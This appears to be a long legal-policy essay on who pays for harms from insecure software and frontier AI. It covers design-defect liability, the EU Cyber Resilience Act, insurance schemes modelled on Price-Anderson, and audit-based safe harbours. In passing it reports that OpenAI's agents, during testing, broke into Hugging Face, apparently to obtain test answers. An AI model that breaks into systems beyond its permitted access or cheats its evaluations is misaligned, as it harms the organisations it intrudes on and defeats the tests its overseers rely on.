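In *Who's Afraid of Products Liability?* (2023), the law professors Chinmayi Sharma and Benjamin Zipursky propose applying the test for defective design to all insecure software. They want a statute that makes software a product and makes licence terms waiving liability unenforceable. A court would then ask whether the maker could and should have chosen a safer design. The maker could be liable even if it had worked hard and followed industry standards. The Strauss Center's *Sharma Discusses Cybersecurity Liability Issues* (2023) summarises their case for preferring product liability to negligence.

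This gives makers a reason to look for risks that no standard mentions yet. It also works better for security flaws than for misbehaving AI models, because the safer design usually exists, namely the same program with the flaw repaired.

A repaired version exists for almost every flaw once somebody has found it. If that were enough to prove a defect, makers would be liable for nearly every successful attack. A court would therefore have to ask whether the maker could reasonably have found the flaw earlier, which brings back much of the inquiry into the company's conduct that the defect model was meant to avoid. Bambauer and Teplinsky (2024), in *Standards of Care and Safe Harbors in Software Liability*, add that comparing designs after the fact is slow and expensive, since both sides need experts on what alternatives existed and what they would have cost.

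Musser instead criticizes proposals that cover only flaws attackers can exploit. In 2017, hackers backed by Russia hid malicious code called NotPetya in a Ukrainian company's accounting software, causing about $10 billion in damage worldwide. CrowdStrike's faulty update caused roughly as much. Most reform proposals could make the Ukrainian company pay, even though it probably could not have stopped the attack, but CrowdStrike would not have to pay because no attacker was involved. The proposals could also encourage makers to rush out untested repairs for minor security flaws, since they would not have to pay if a repair crashed customers' computers.

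He would instead hold makers to something like a malpractice standard for all harmful bugs, but keep total liability manageable by letting only their customers and others in a similarly close contractual relationship sue. Delta could sue under this rule, but its passengers could not. AI-assisted attacks will probably injure many people who have no contract with anyone responsible.

### The American plan and the European law

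The US government adopted part of this programme in its National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023. The Biden administration promised to work with Congress on a law making software companies liable for insecure products. According to the strategy text quoted in Techdirt's *Move Over, Software Developers*, the law would have stopped makers with market power from "fully disclaiming liability by contract" and set higher standards for high-risk uses. It would also have given a safe harbour to makers that developed their software securely.

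Congress has not passed such a law. Lipner (2024), in *Incentives for Improving Software Security*, agreed with the plan's aim that users should not bear the risk, but preferred to use an executive order on federal purchasing to make suppliers disclose how they develop software. In June 2025 President Trump revoked much of a later Biden order that had added security requirements for federal contractors. Musser, writing late that year, saw no sign that the new administration was interested in software liability and thought it would probably take a major attack on the government to change that.

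The European Union has chosen regulation, through its Cyber Resilience Act. Since September 11, 2026, makers of software and connected devices have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and to send a fuller notification within 72 hours. From December 11, 2027, when the main duties begin, they will have to sell products without known exploitable flaws, ship them with secure default settings and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

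The Act does not compensate victims. But breaking one of its safety rules can lead a court to presume a defect under the revised Product Liability Directive. For individuals who lose data, the two laws together therefore come fairly close to what Dempsey wants. Businesses still have to rely on their contracts and national law.

### When finding flaws becomes cheap

Old, insecure software was tolerable partly because finding its flaws took skilled people a long time. Swarztrauber says this was its only protection. Anthropic's Mythos model, which finds and exploits such flaws, became available to selected banks and infrastructure companies in April 2026. Ramakrishnan quotes Anthropic as saying that one of its models had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A comment on *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* quotes the security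 specialist Bruce Schneier as saying that Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 flaws in Firefox and has fixed them (Schneier, 2026).

The blog *Everything an AI Knows about another AI* (2026) reports that in a search costing about $20,000, Mythos found a flaw that could crash an operating system, although the successful run cost less than $50. The larger figure matters in court, because nobody knows beforehand which run will succeed. Mythos also found a 16-year-old flaw in a video program. Automated tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw, so missing it in 2020 was hardly careless.

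Cheap AI searches for software flaws change the result of the Hand test, which compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents. Suppose a company sells booking software to clinics, and there is a 2% chance each year that an attacker will exploit a serious flaw and cost the clinics $20 million. The expected harm is $400,000 a year. Specialists could review the code for $1 million a year. An AI search would cost $20,000, plus $80,000 of staff time to check and repair what it finds. Suppose either option would prevent half the harm.

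| Precaution | Yearly cost | Harm prevented at a 2% chance of attack | Harm prevented at a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review by specialists | $1 million | $200,000 | $1 million |
| AI search and repairs | $100,000 | $200,000 | $1 million |

At a 2% chance of attack, skipping the specialists' review is reasonable but skipping the AI search is negligent. If attackers get similar models and the chance rises to 10% (last column), the AI search is worth ten times its cost and the specialists' review breaks even.

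A court would judge the company by the tools it could have used at the time. In April 2026 a small software firm could not have bought access to Mythos, so not using it was not a breach. That excuse is weakening because, as Security Boulevard's *Whack-a-Mole on Steroids* (2026) notes, other developers' models have comparable abilities and smaller open-source models are catching up. The article says that not using such tools may eventually count as negligence. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a jury could reach that conclusion even before most of the industry uses them, as tug owners were found negligent for lacking radios before most tugs carried them.

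The same change would shrink Dempsey's safe harbour, which protects makers from liability for flaws that are hard to find, because fewer flaws will be hard to find.

Repairing flaws is still slow. Security Boulevard points out that most large organisations already know of more flaws than their engineers can fix. If a search finds 1,000 flaws, a company that repairs the fifty most dangerous in the first month has probably acted reasonably. One that leaves a critical flaw unrepaired for a year will struggle to justify the delay to a jury, because the search results prove that it knew. AI can write repairs too, but a faulty repair could disable medical devices or corrupt a database, and a company that installed it without testing might be liable for that damage instead.

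Operators face a similar dilemma over when to install updates. In September 2026 Schneier agreed with Microsoft that the time available to install a security update had shrunk to "immediately", because AI can work out from the update how to attack anyone who hasn't installed it. A hospital that tests every update for a month before installing it, which used to be prudent, may now be careless, but one that installed CrowdStrike's update at once would have regretted it. The sensible rule is probably to ask whether the operator could test urgent updates within hours and undo bad ones, and to expect much more of a hospital chain than of a village surgery.

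### A stolen model

The hardest case for these rules may be an AI developer that is the operator with weak security. Suppose a thief bribes a contractor, copies the weights of a model that is very good at hacking, removes its safeguards and uses it to shut down a hospital's computers for a week. A patient dies because her ambulance has to go elsewhere, and the hospital loses $30 million in income. Her family and the hospital both sue the developer for negligence.

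Plaintiffs first have to show that the developer owed them a duty to guard against theft. *Kline* helps only a little, because it protected the landlord's own tenants. The Florida ruling about stolen anthrax is more useful because it protected strangers. Courts also tend to demand more evidence that a crime was foreseeable when the precaution is expensive. In *Posecai v. Wal-Mart* (1999), Louisiana's highest court said that a shop needs to hire guards only if crime there is highly foreseeable, though a lower degree of foreseeability may be enough to require cheaper measures. A developer that has warned governments about spies stealing its models would struggle to argue that the theft was unforeseeable.

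Whether an AI company took reasonable care to prevent the theft of its model's weights depends on who the thief was. Suppose limiting who can copy the weights costs $5 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of theft from 4% to 1%. If a theft would cost other people $500 million, the precaution prevents $15 million in expected harm a year, and a company that omits it is negligent. Keeping out a national intelligence service might cost another $1 billion a year and lower the chance from 1% to 0.5%. That prevents only $2.5 million in expected harm a year, so a court wouldn't require it, and the victims of a theft by a foreign state might get nothing.

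Causation is likely to be the most disputed issue. The evidence that the attacker used the stolen model is on the attacker's own computers. Even if the police seize them, the developer can argue that a freely downloadable model would have worked just as well. This argument gets stronger as open models improve, so a theft may create serious liability only for the months when the stolen model is clearly ahead of them. The developer may also argue that two crimes, the theft and the attack, came between its carelessness and the harm. A court should give that argument little weight, because the duty exists to guard against those crimes.

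If the plaintiffs overcome these obstacles, the family can recover for the death, but the economic loss rule would probably bar the hospital from recovering its $30 million. The developer would then pay for only a fraction of the harm. It already has a reason to protect the weights from rivals, who could use them to take its customers, but a criminal who only wants to extort money from hospitals wouldn't take any.

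### State laws that shield careful firms

Several states have limited the liability of companies with good security. In 2018, Ohio became the first to give businesses a defence against tort claims over data breaches if their security programmes reasonably conformed to a recognised framework. Choi notes in *NIST's Software Un-Standards* that the legislature relied mainly on frameworks from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Utah followed with a similar defence, while Connecticut protects such companies only from punitive damages. These laws mostly help organisations that hold people's data, not the makers of the software they use.

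The advantage of the shield for a company is knowing in advance what it has to do. But NIST's frameworks generally tell each organisation to choose precautions to suit its own risks, so two experts can still disagree about whether a company "reasonably" conformed. The shield helps a company very little if it has to go through a trial to prove that it conformed.

More exact conditions create the opposite problem. Bambauer and Teplinsky warn that the minimum can become a maximum, since a company gains nothing in court by doing more than the safe harbour requires. An old checklist would also protect a company that ignored cheap AI searches, a precaution now justified under the Hand test. Ohio gives companies a year to adapt when a framework changes. That may have been quick enough in 2018, but the legislature can't count on framework updates to keep pace with the models.

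Outside certification could settle whether a company qualifies, but it is expensive, and Bambauer and Teplinsky cite the Defense Department's contractor certification program as a warning. They also expect large companies to lobby for costly requirements that do little for security but keep smaller competitors out. Texas tried to avoid this with a 2025 law that protects only businesses with fewer than 250 employees from punitive damages. Its requirements are lighter for the smallest businesses, such as password rules and staff training for those with fewer than 20 employees.

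### Open-source authors and the size of the bill

Much commercial software contains code that volunteers wrote and gave away. In 2021 researchers found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program that records what a computer system does. As many as 93% of cloud servers used it. A volunteer facing liability for all those servers would stop publishing code. Schneier argues in *Software Liabilities and Free Software* that free software should be exempt from the liability rules because its author and its user have no business relationship.

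A complete exemption for free code could let a company escape liability by building its product from that code. The usual solution is to make the company that assembles and sells the finished product responsible for everything in it. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, created by Congress, proposed this for known flaws that the seller had not fixed. The Atlantic Council (2022) asks which company in the chain should be liable and how long its duty should last after the sale. Making sellers liable would give them a reason to check the free code they use, and perhaps to pay someone to maintain it. It would still be harder on a five-person company than on Microsoft, which can spread the cost of checking over millions of customers.

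Even with the right defendant, it is unclear how to measure the loss. One federal agency spent 33,000 hours dealing with the Log4j flaw, and much of that work would have been necessary even if no attacker had tried to exploit the flaw. Courts generally treat such work as repairs that the customer has to pay for. Delta's $500 million loss from the CrowdStrike failure is disputed because Delta took five days to recover, while American and United were almost back to normal within three. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's old computer systems for the difference.

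Musser (2025), in *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software*, observes that reformers have concentrated on when a maker should be liable and have mostly neglected how much it should then pay. If Congress had simply abolished the economic loss rule for software, CrowdStrike could have owed $10 billion for a single bad update, more than twice its revenue that year. A statute could instead let outsiders recover the direct cost of restoring their systems and data but not their lost profits. Many losses would go uncompensated, but the maker would pay for harm that courts can measure from invoices and time sheets.

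## Require insurance, with the state covering the largest losses

A company can pay damages only if it has the money, so several scholars want to require frontier AI developers to carry liability insurance, with the government covering disasters too large for insurers. American states require drivers to carry liability insurance for the same reason. Massachusetts began in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the think tank CSIS.

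Compulsory insurance would guarantee victims some money even if the developer went bankrupt. It would also make the developer pay for its risks every year instead of only after a disaster. Suppose a start-up with $50 million in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $400 million in harm. Without insurance, it couldn't pay for most of that harm, so it has little reason to buy a precaution that would halve the chance. If the law requires it to carry $400 million of cover, an insurer has to charge at least $4 million a year to break even, and can take $2 million off the premium in return for the precaution.

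The largest developers don't fit this example. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover, and Alphabet or Microsoft could pay that much themselves. Cristian Trout, one of the main advocates of compulsory insurance, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance but did not fund this research. He thinks even rich developers take too little care, because they are racing each other and because their safety research also benefits competitors. The developer most willing to race ahead may also be the one that most underestimates the danger, so Trout, like Weil, wants an insurer to check its judgement.

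### How an insurer would price a developer

An insurer prices a policy by estimating the claims it will have to pay, then adding its expenses and the cost of holding capital for years with unusually high claims. Car insurers can estimate claims from millions of past accidents. For AI agents, *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes estimating losses from how the agent behaves, where a company deploys it and what the company's customers could lose.

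Suppose tests show that an office agent wrongly deletes a customer's data once every 100,000 tasks, at an average cost of $20,000. If the agent performs ten million tasks a year, its insurer should expect 100 deletions and $2 million in claims. The insurer might charge $3 million, and offer a $1 million discount if the developer makes the agent ask before deleting anything and new tests show half as many errors. The insurer could not price a catastrophe this way, because no practical number of tests would reveal a 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster each year.

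When insurance is voluntary, the riskiest companies have the most reason to buy it, which economists call adverse selection. Suppose one developer's expected losses are $2 million a year and another's are $10 million, but the insurer can't tell which is which. If it charges each $6 million, the careful developer drops out and the insurer has to charge the other $10 million. Compulsory insurance keeps the careful developer in, but that developer overpays by $4 million a year until the insurer can tell the two apart.

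Insurance also gives a company less reason to be careful, because someone else will pay for the harm. This is called moral hazard. Insurers respond by making the company pay the first part of any loss, inspecting its precautions, and refusing claims if it broke the policy's conditions. Trout accepts that insurance reduces harm only if these measures outweigh the moral hazard.

AI also creates an unusual danger that many losses will arrive at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million to a faulty AI system. If the failures are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year and will almost never pay more than $20 million. If all the companies use the same model, and a single flaw would make it fail for all of them, the insurer usually pays nothing but has a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion. It still expects to pay $10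 million a year on average, but it needs about fifty times as much money in reserve.

### The nuclear model

Private insurers were unwilling to cover nuclear power on their own in the 1950s, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The Act makes reactor owners carry insurance, makes them share the cost of a large accident, and caps what they owe. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives these figures for an accident at one large reactor:

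| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The site's insurer | $500 million |
| Industry pool | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | About $750 million |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Whoever Congress decides | Not fixed |

Reactor owners pay into the industry pool only after an accident, and they pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year. Victims of a very large accident could therefore wait more than six years for all the money. In return for the cap on their liability, owners give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation.

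So far no accident has cost more than the private insurance could pay. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. In 2025 the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million, or roughly 0.2% of the cover. The insurer, American Nuclear Insurers, employs nuclear engineers to inspect the plants and adjusts premiums based on what they find.

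The industry pool may be the most useful part for AI, because it gives each company a reason to worry about its competitors' safety. But dividing $15 billion among a handful of developers would be harder than dividing it among 95 reactors. If five developers shared it equally, each would owe $3 billion, even if another company caused the accident.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), whose contributors include AIUC and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, proposes a similar arrangement for AI catastrophes. According to CSIS, private insurance would cover roughly the first $500 million, an industry pool would cover the next tens of billions, and the government would pay for any losses above that. In exchange, the government could require security measures or charge premiums.

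CSIS points out that a reactor accident happens in one known place, while a flawed model could cause losses at thousands of companies. If a model corrupted records at 3,000 clinics over two months, insurers would want to call it one disaster, so that the pool and the government would help pay, but the government might call it 3,000 small accidents. The statute would have to specify who decides whether the losses count as one event, and by what test.

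### Trout's state insurer

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout proposes that the government insure AI developers against harm that no private insurer could cover. He wants developers to pay fees that reflect how dangerous their models are. He objects to the fees that the government charged nuclear plants under the Price-Anderson Act because they depended only on a plant's maximum power, so an owner could not lower them by running the plant more safely.

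Developers would have to participate if they trained models using more than a certain amount of computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of their algorithms. They would pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate the cost of various disasters and survey experts, including the developers, about how likely each one is. If the experts estimated a one in 20,000 chance that a run would lead to a $2 trillion disaster, the fee would be $100 million.

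Developers have a reason to understate the danger, and other experts may not think hard about it. Trout would therefore pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say, and the method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. For example, if 30% of experts put the risk above one in 10,000 when the group had expected only 15% to do so, those experts earn a bonus. In theory, an expert who expects most of the others to be honest does best by being honest too. The agency could also ignore a developer's own estimate when setting that developer's fee.

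The method rewards honest opinions, which may still be wrong. If nearly all the experts overlook the same danger, the fee will be too low.

Trout would use some of the money to support safety research, through a formula that favours projects with several backers. A project's total funding is the sum of the square roots of the contributions, squared. If one developer gives a project $4 million, the state adds nothing. If four developers give $1 million each, the project receives $16 million, of which the state pays $12 million. This gives developers a reason to share the cost of research that would help them all.

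Trout recommends tying the fee to computing power. A fee based only on computing power would repeat the mistake he finds in the nuclear fees, because a developer could not lower it by containing its models better. He also mentions setting fees for each developer individually, which the proposal seems to need.

The scheme is partly an alternative to Weil's punitive damages for near misses. Trout doubts that such awards would survive a constitutional challenge. He also thinks accidents that reliably indicate catastrophic risk may be hard to find, and that juries would ignore much of the available information and vary widely in their estimates of the risk. He expects the awards to give developers such an unclear signal that they might spend money on lawyers instead of safety.

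A fee avoids some of these problems because developers know what they owe before training and nobody has to wait for an accident. But Trout's experts would still have to guess the probability of a disaster, often for a model that did not exist yet, whereas Weil's jury would know how a particular model had failed. The fee also can't compensate anyone for human extinction. In that case, Trout says, it is effectively a tax on risk, much like the tax on expected harm that Shavell proposed.

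### A narrow requirement, and one that rises with danger

In his 2025 paper, Trout describes a private insurance requirement that he thinks would fail. It would cover many companies and many small accidents, with limits of around $100 million. Insurers would underprice policies to win customers and exclude catastrophes wherever the law let them. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company and so provide no outside check.

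He would instead require insurance only from a few major developers and only for catastrophes, and he would ban such captives. Ideally, the developers would form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), he adds that if the developers refuse, the government could make insurers offer cover through a joint company. He prefers to combine compulsory insurance with strict liability. In negligence cases, courts often judge companies by their industry's safety standards, so a single insurer for the whole industry could reduce claims by keeping those standards low.

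Weil would also require insurance, but the amount would increase with the danger of a model's capabilities. For example, a model that only drafts documents might need $50 million of cover, while one that can break into hospital networks without help might need $10 billion. A developer that could not find an insurer would have to make the model safer or keep it off the market. This rule would apply to a small company with a very dangerous model, which a threshold based on computing power might miss.

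Developers would have to be insured before they start testing a model, because OpenAI was still testing its agents when they broke into Hugging Face. The compulsory policy would also have to cover Weil's near-miss damages, which are punitive. California and New York generally do not allow insurers to pay punitive damages, so those states would have to change that rule.

### What insurers sold in 2025 and 2026

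Frontier developers can't currently buy anything close to $10 billion of AI cover. In 2025 OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though Semafor notes that the figure is disputed. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of the $1.5 billion it agreed to pay to settle a copyright suit. In the filing, Anthropic also warns investors that a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can pay. EconoFact reports that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead, and CSIS says that OpenAI and Anthropic have both explored captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure.

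Many of the general insurance policies held by ordinary businesses don't mention AI, so they probably cover some of the harm it causes. According to CSIS, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* found that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies whose premiums didn't reflect it.

Insurers have begun to exclude these risks. A standard exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies took effect in January 2026. By September, more than 60 insurers had asked state regulators to approve AI exclusions, and regulators had granted over 80% of such requests. Some insurers may never use them, and AIG says it has no current plans to do so. W.R. Berkley's exclusion applies to any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Read literally, it would remove a company's coverage for a claim if the plaintiff merely alleged that AI was involved.

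Other insurers have started selling policies designed for AI. Armilla offers up to $25 million of cover and AIUC up to $50 million. Munich Re will pay if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. AIUC's approach is closest to what Trout proposes, because customers must meet its safety standard and pass outside tests every quarter. But AIUC's $50 million limit is 0.5% of the roughly $10 billion in damage that NotPetya caused.

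### Whether insurers would make developers safer

Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. CSIS summarises research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that insurers competed on price instead of demanding better security, did only superficial checks of customers' precautions, and routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which may have encouraged more attacks. They doubt that insurers would do better with AI.

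Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously and insist on basic protections such as a second login step. He also thinks an insurer that covers a whole industry has more reason to invest in safety, because a competitor can't take its customers after it has made them safer. This argument supports his mutual but gives little support to just requiring every developer to buy a policy. The argument also assumes that the insurer can examine the models. CSIS reports that underwriters have struggled to assess Anthropic's Mythos because they don't have access to it. An insurance requirement would therefore have to give insurers the right to test models.

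Critics also say that insurers can't price AI risk without a record of past losses. Trout answers that every new risk starts without one, and that AI systems are much cheaper to test than nuclear plants. He says insurers in the 1970s put the chance of a serious nuclear incident at about one in 400 per reactor per year. Their estimate turned out to be roughly right, while a government report had put the chance at one in 20,000.

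His own case studies are less encouraging about unforeseen dangers. Insurers had not priced in an attack like that of September 11, 2001. They lost $32.5 billion and then withdrew much of their terrorism cover. A type of failure that no test looks for could catch AI insurers unprepared in the same way. CSIS recommends a national database of AI incidents, modelled on the one where pilots confidentially report near misses. The database would help insurers price common failures sooner than catastrophes.

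The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think worries about whether AI risks can be insured are exaggerated. They argue that insurers already pay some AI claims under existing policies and that a specialised market will grow, as one did for cyber risk. They may well be right about ordinary losses, but such a market would not necessarily cover the disasters that worry Trout.

### Whether a cap subsidises danger

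Critics of Price-Anderson call its liability cap a subsidy, because the public may have to pay for the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, but liability for a similar three-reactor accident in the United States would be capped at $47.8 billion. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-backed insurance for AI could likewise let companies keep the profits while the public bears the losses.

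Suppose a developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in harm, and the law caps its liability at $16 billion. Its expected harm is $100 million a year, but it can expect to pay only $16 million. The $84 million difference is a subsidy, which the government could remove by charging a yearly fee of that amount. A fee that fell as the developer became safer would also give it a reason to take precautions.

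Without the fee, the effect of the cap depends on how rich the developer is. A developer worth $5 billion could not pay $16 billion anyway, so the cap costs its victims nothing. But Alphabet is worth trillions and could probably pay the full $100 billion, so the cap would save it $84 billion.

A legislature can require insurance without capping liability. For example, a driver who causes more harm than her policy covers still owes the rest. Congress capped nuclear liability because it wanted companies to build reactors and they would not build them without a cap. Frontier developers are already building their models without one, so the case for capping their liability is much weaker.

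### When the attacker is not a person

Insurance does little for victims if the insurer can refuse to pay. After the Hugging Face breach, the law firm Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026) left open whether insurers would treat an intrusion by an AI model as an ordinary cyber event. The answer will depend largely on each policy's wording. The policyholder generally has to show that the policy covers the loss, and the insurer has to show that an exclusion applies. Courts tend to read ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favour.

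| If the policy | A court would probably find |
|---|---|
| Covers unauthorised access to the policyholder's computers | Cover, because the wording does not ask who broke in or why |
| Covers only malicious attacks | A real dispute, because no person meant any harm |
| Covers misuse by a "user", defined as an employee or contractor | No cover for an agent's actions |
| Excludes any use of AI | No cover |

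In a dispute over the word "malicious", a judge could ask whether a person who did the same thing would have acted maliciously. That test would not settle the Hugging Face case, because a person who broke in to steal test answers would be dishonest but might not want to damage anything. The judge could also decide that the word is ambiguous when applied to software and rule for the policyholder.

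Courts have already refused to apply an old exclusion to a new kind of attack. The drug maker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion for damage from the NotPetya cyberattack, and its insurers relied on an exclusion for acts of war. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, and the parties settled the following January. The ruling gave insurers a strong reason to write exclusions that name new risks, and in July 2026 the company that drafts many standard policies confirmed it was working on exclusions for AI agents.

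California law lets a developer's own liability insurance cover negligence but not wilful acts. A victim who proves that a developer knowingly caused a break-in, as section 502 requires, could therefore lose access to that insurance. Pleading negligence may not avoid this. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than twenty insurers did not have to defend Meta against social media addiction claims, although the plaintiffs had alleged negligent design. A law requiring insurance could protect victims by making the insurer pay them first, then letting it recover the money from the developer if the act was wilful.

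## Limit liability for companies that meet audited safety standards

Compulsory insurance would make developers pay more for the harm they might cause, but Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI policy in 2025, wants to reduce their liability. In comments on his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he proposes "limiting or eliminating most tort liability" for developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. Several bills would instead offer a safe harbour to developers that pass an outside audit or publish safety information.

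### The case for less liability

Ball objects mainly to who decides lawsuits over AI disasters. People with no training in machine learning have to judge whether a developer tested its model well enough, and he thinks leaving such questions to "random judges and juries" is "no way to run a civilization".

A verdict also settles only one case. Suppose a developer tests its agents on a network with a restricted link to the internet. A jury in Ohio finds this reasonable, and a year later a jury in Texas finds it careless and awards $200 million. The developer now knows that using the link could make it liable in Texas, but it still doesn't know what precautions would be enough. With a written standard, the developer could know that before running the test.

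Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas law school, objects to states setting rules for the whole country. He thinks states may regulate how people use AI within their borders, but that Congress should regulate how models are trained. If California decides how developers train their models, the decision also affects people in Ohio, who have no vote on it. Tort verdicts in one state can affect other states in a similar way, because a developer can hardly train a separate model for each state.

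State safety rules conflict less than this suggests, at least so far. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the laws of California, New York and Illinois share a template that has "effectively become a national standard", although they differ on audits and whistleblowers. Tort law varies more between states, for instance on liability for purely financial loss, but car and ladder manufacturers already manage such differences.

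Developers also can't foresee every use of a general tool. A lawnmower company can list most of the ways people will hurt themselves with its product, but a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, some of whom mean harm. Ball's formal proposal, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), focuses on this problem. Private bodies that the government authorises and oversees would certify developers that choose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of the models. This protection presumably wouldn't cover the Hugging Face breach, since no customer was involved.

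Ball would leave much of the rest to contracts between companies and their customers about who bears which risks. One of his readers replies that a stranger injured by an AI system has no contract with anyone. Somebody has to bear the loss, and the developer could have prevented it much more easily than the stranger. Ball answers that advocates of AI safety are preoccupied with such bystanders and that contracts can protect some of them, but he accepts that contracts do not deal with catastrophes. His argument seems weakest for hacking, where most victims are strangers to the developer.

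Lawsuits are slow and expensive, but the same reader points out that the expense usually hurts the victim more than the company. That is a reason to make lawsuits cheaper rather than abolish them, since abolishing them would save the legal fees but leave the victim with the whole loss.

A better economic argument for a safe harbour is that it can give companies a reason to meet a safety standard when they don't have to pay for all the harm they cause. Suppose a developer's agents cause $80 million in harm a year, but only one victim in four can trace the harm to the company, so it expects to pay $20 million. Meeting a strict safety standard would cost $18 million a year and cut the harm to $20 million, of which the company would pay $5 million. Its total cost would be $23 million, so it would save $3 million by ignoring the standard. If certification brought full immunity, the company would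 pay only the $18 million and would choose to be certified. Harm would fall by $60 million a year, but the remaining victims would get no compensation.

### How each scheme works

Three schemes set very different terms for such a bargain. California's SB 813 became law in September 2026. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the federal RISE Act in June 2025, and Illinois legislators considered SB 3444 in the spring of 2026.

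| | California's SB 813 | RISE Act | Illinois SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the developer | A private auditor approved by the state | Nobody | Nobody outside the company |
| What the developer must do | Have an audit, if it wants one | Publish documents about the model and keep them current | Publish a safety protocol and a report on its tests |
| Protection from lawsuits | None, but the audit counts as evidence | Immunity for errors when professionals use the product for clients | Immunity for catastrophes |
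| What loses the protection | Not applicable | Recklessness, wilful misconduct or outdated documents | Causing the harm intentionally or recklessly |

SB 813 began as something close to Ball's bargain. In the 2025 version, the Attorney General would have designated private certifiers for three-year renewable terms, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB813*. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes a legal presumption that could have protected the developers of certified models in civil suits. The bill's source was Fathom, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The legislature later considered a state commission that would write a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard", according to a California Assembly committee's analysis.

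The final law has neither the presumption nor the commission. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, gives a state agency until January 1, 2028, to decide how auditors qualify as "independent verification organizations". The agency must also set procedures for suspending auditors, taking into account factors such as conflicts of interest and false statements in audit reports. A developer may pay its auditor a market rate, but the payment may not depend on the result. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework voluntary. A companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

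In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". This wording is a little odd because it also covers audits that the developer failed. A judge would probably let the jury hear the result too, so an audit could help the victim as easily as the company.

The RISE Act protects developers whose products are used by "learned professionals", such as doctors and lawyers. Suppose a developer discloses that its scan-reading tool often misses tumours smaller than five millimetres, and a radiologist who relies on the tool alone misses one. The patient can sue the radiologist but not the developer. If the developer discovers a new kind of failure, it has 30 days to update its documents.

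That is sensible when the professional can check the tool's work. But if the tool misses a large tumour for a reason nobody had noticed, and a careful radiologist would have trusted it, the radiologist was not negligent and the developer is immune, so the patient gets no compensation. As AI tools become more accurate than the people supervising them, more errors will be of this kind.

### The Illinois bill and OpenAI

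The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026) would have given developers much more protection from liability while requiring less of them. A developer would not have been liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. It also had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from an AI acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

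To qualify, the developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a summary of its test results. The developer had to state in the protocol whether it would use outside testers, but it did not have to use them. It did not have to publish anything new for a model it expected to be no more dangerous than one it had already evaluated. It could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's code for general-purpose models or by letting a federal agency test its models, provided it had a similar safety protocol.

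The immunity applied only to the largest disasters. If a developer's carelessness let an agent kill 99 people and injure nobody else, the families could sue for negligence, but they could not if it killed 100. The Future of Life Institute's model bill instead uses that number to make developers strictly liable once 100 people die. Even if a disaster bankrupted a developer, its assets could pay for part of the harm, and the richest developers could pay a great deal. This weakens the argument that victims lose less from immunity than it seems because the developer would go bankrupt anyway.

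Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, reports that the law professor Anat Lior objected to the requirement of intent or recklessness. Lior said that the law typically disregards the defendant's state of mind for highly dangerous activities. Weil called the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get nearly total protection from liability for extreme events in exchange for very little. Anthropic also opposed the bill.

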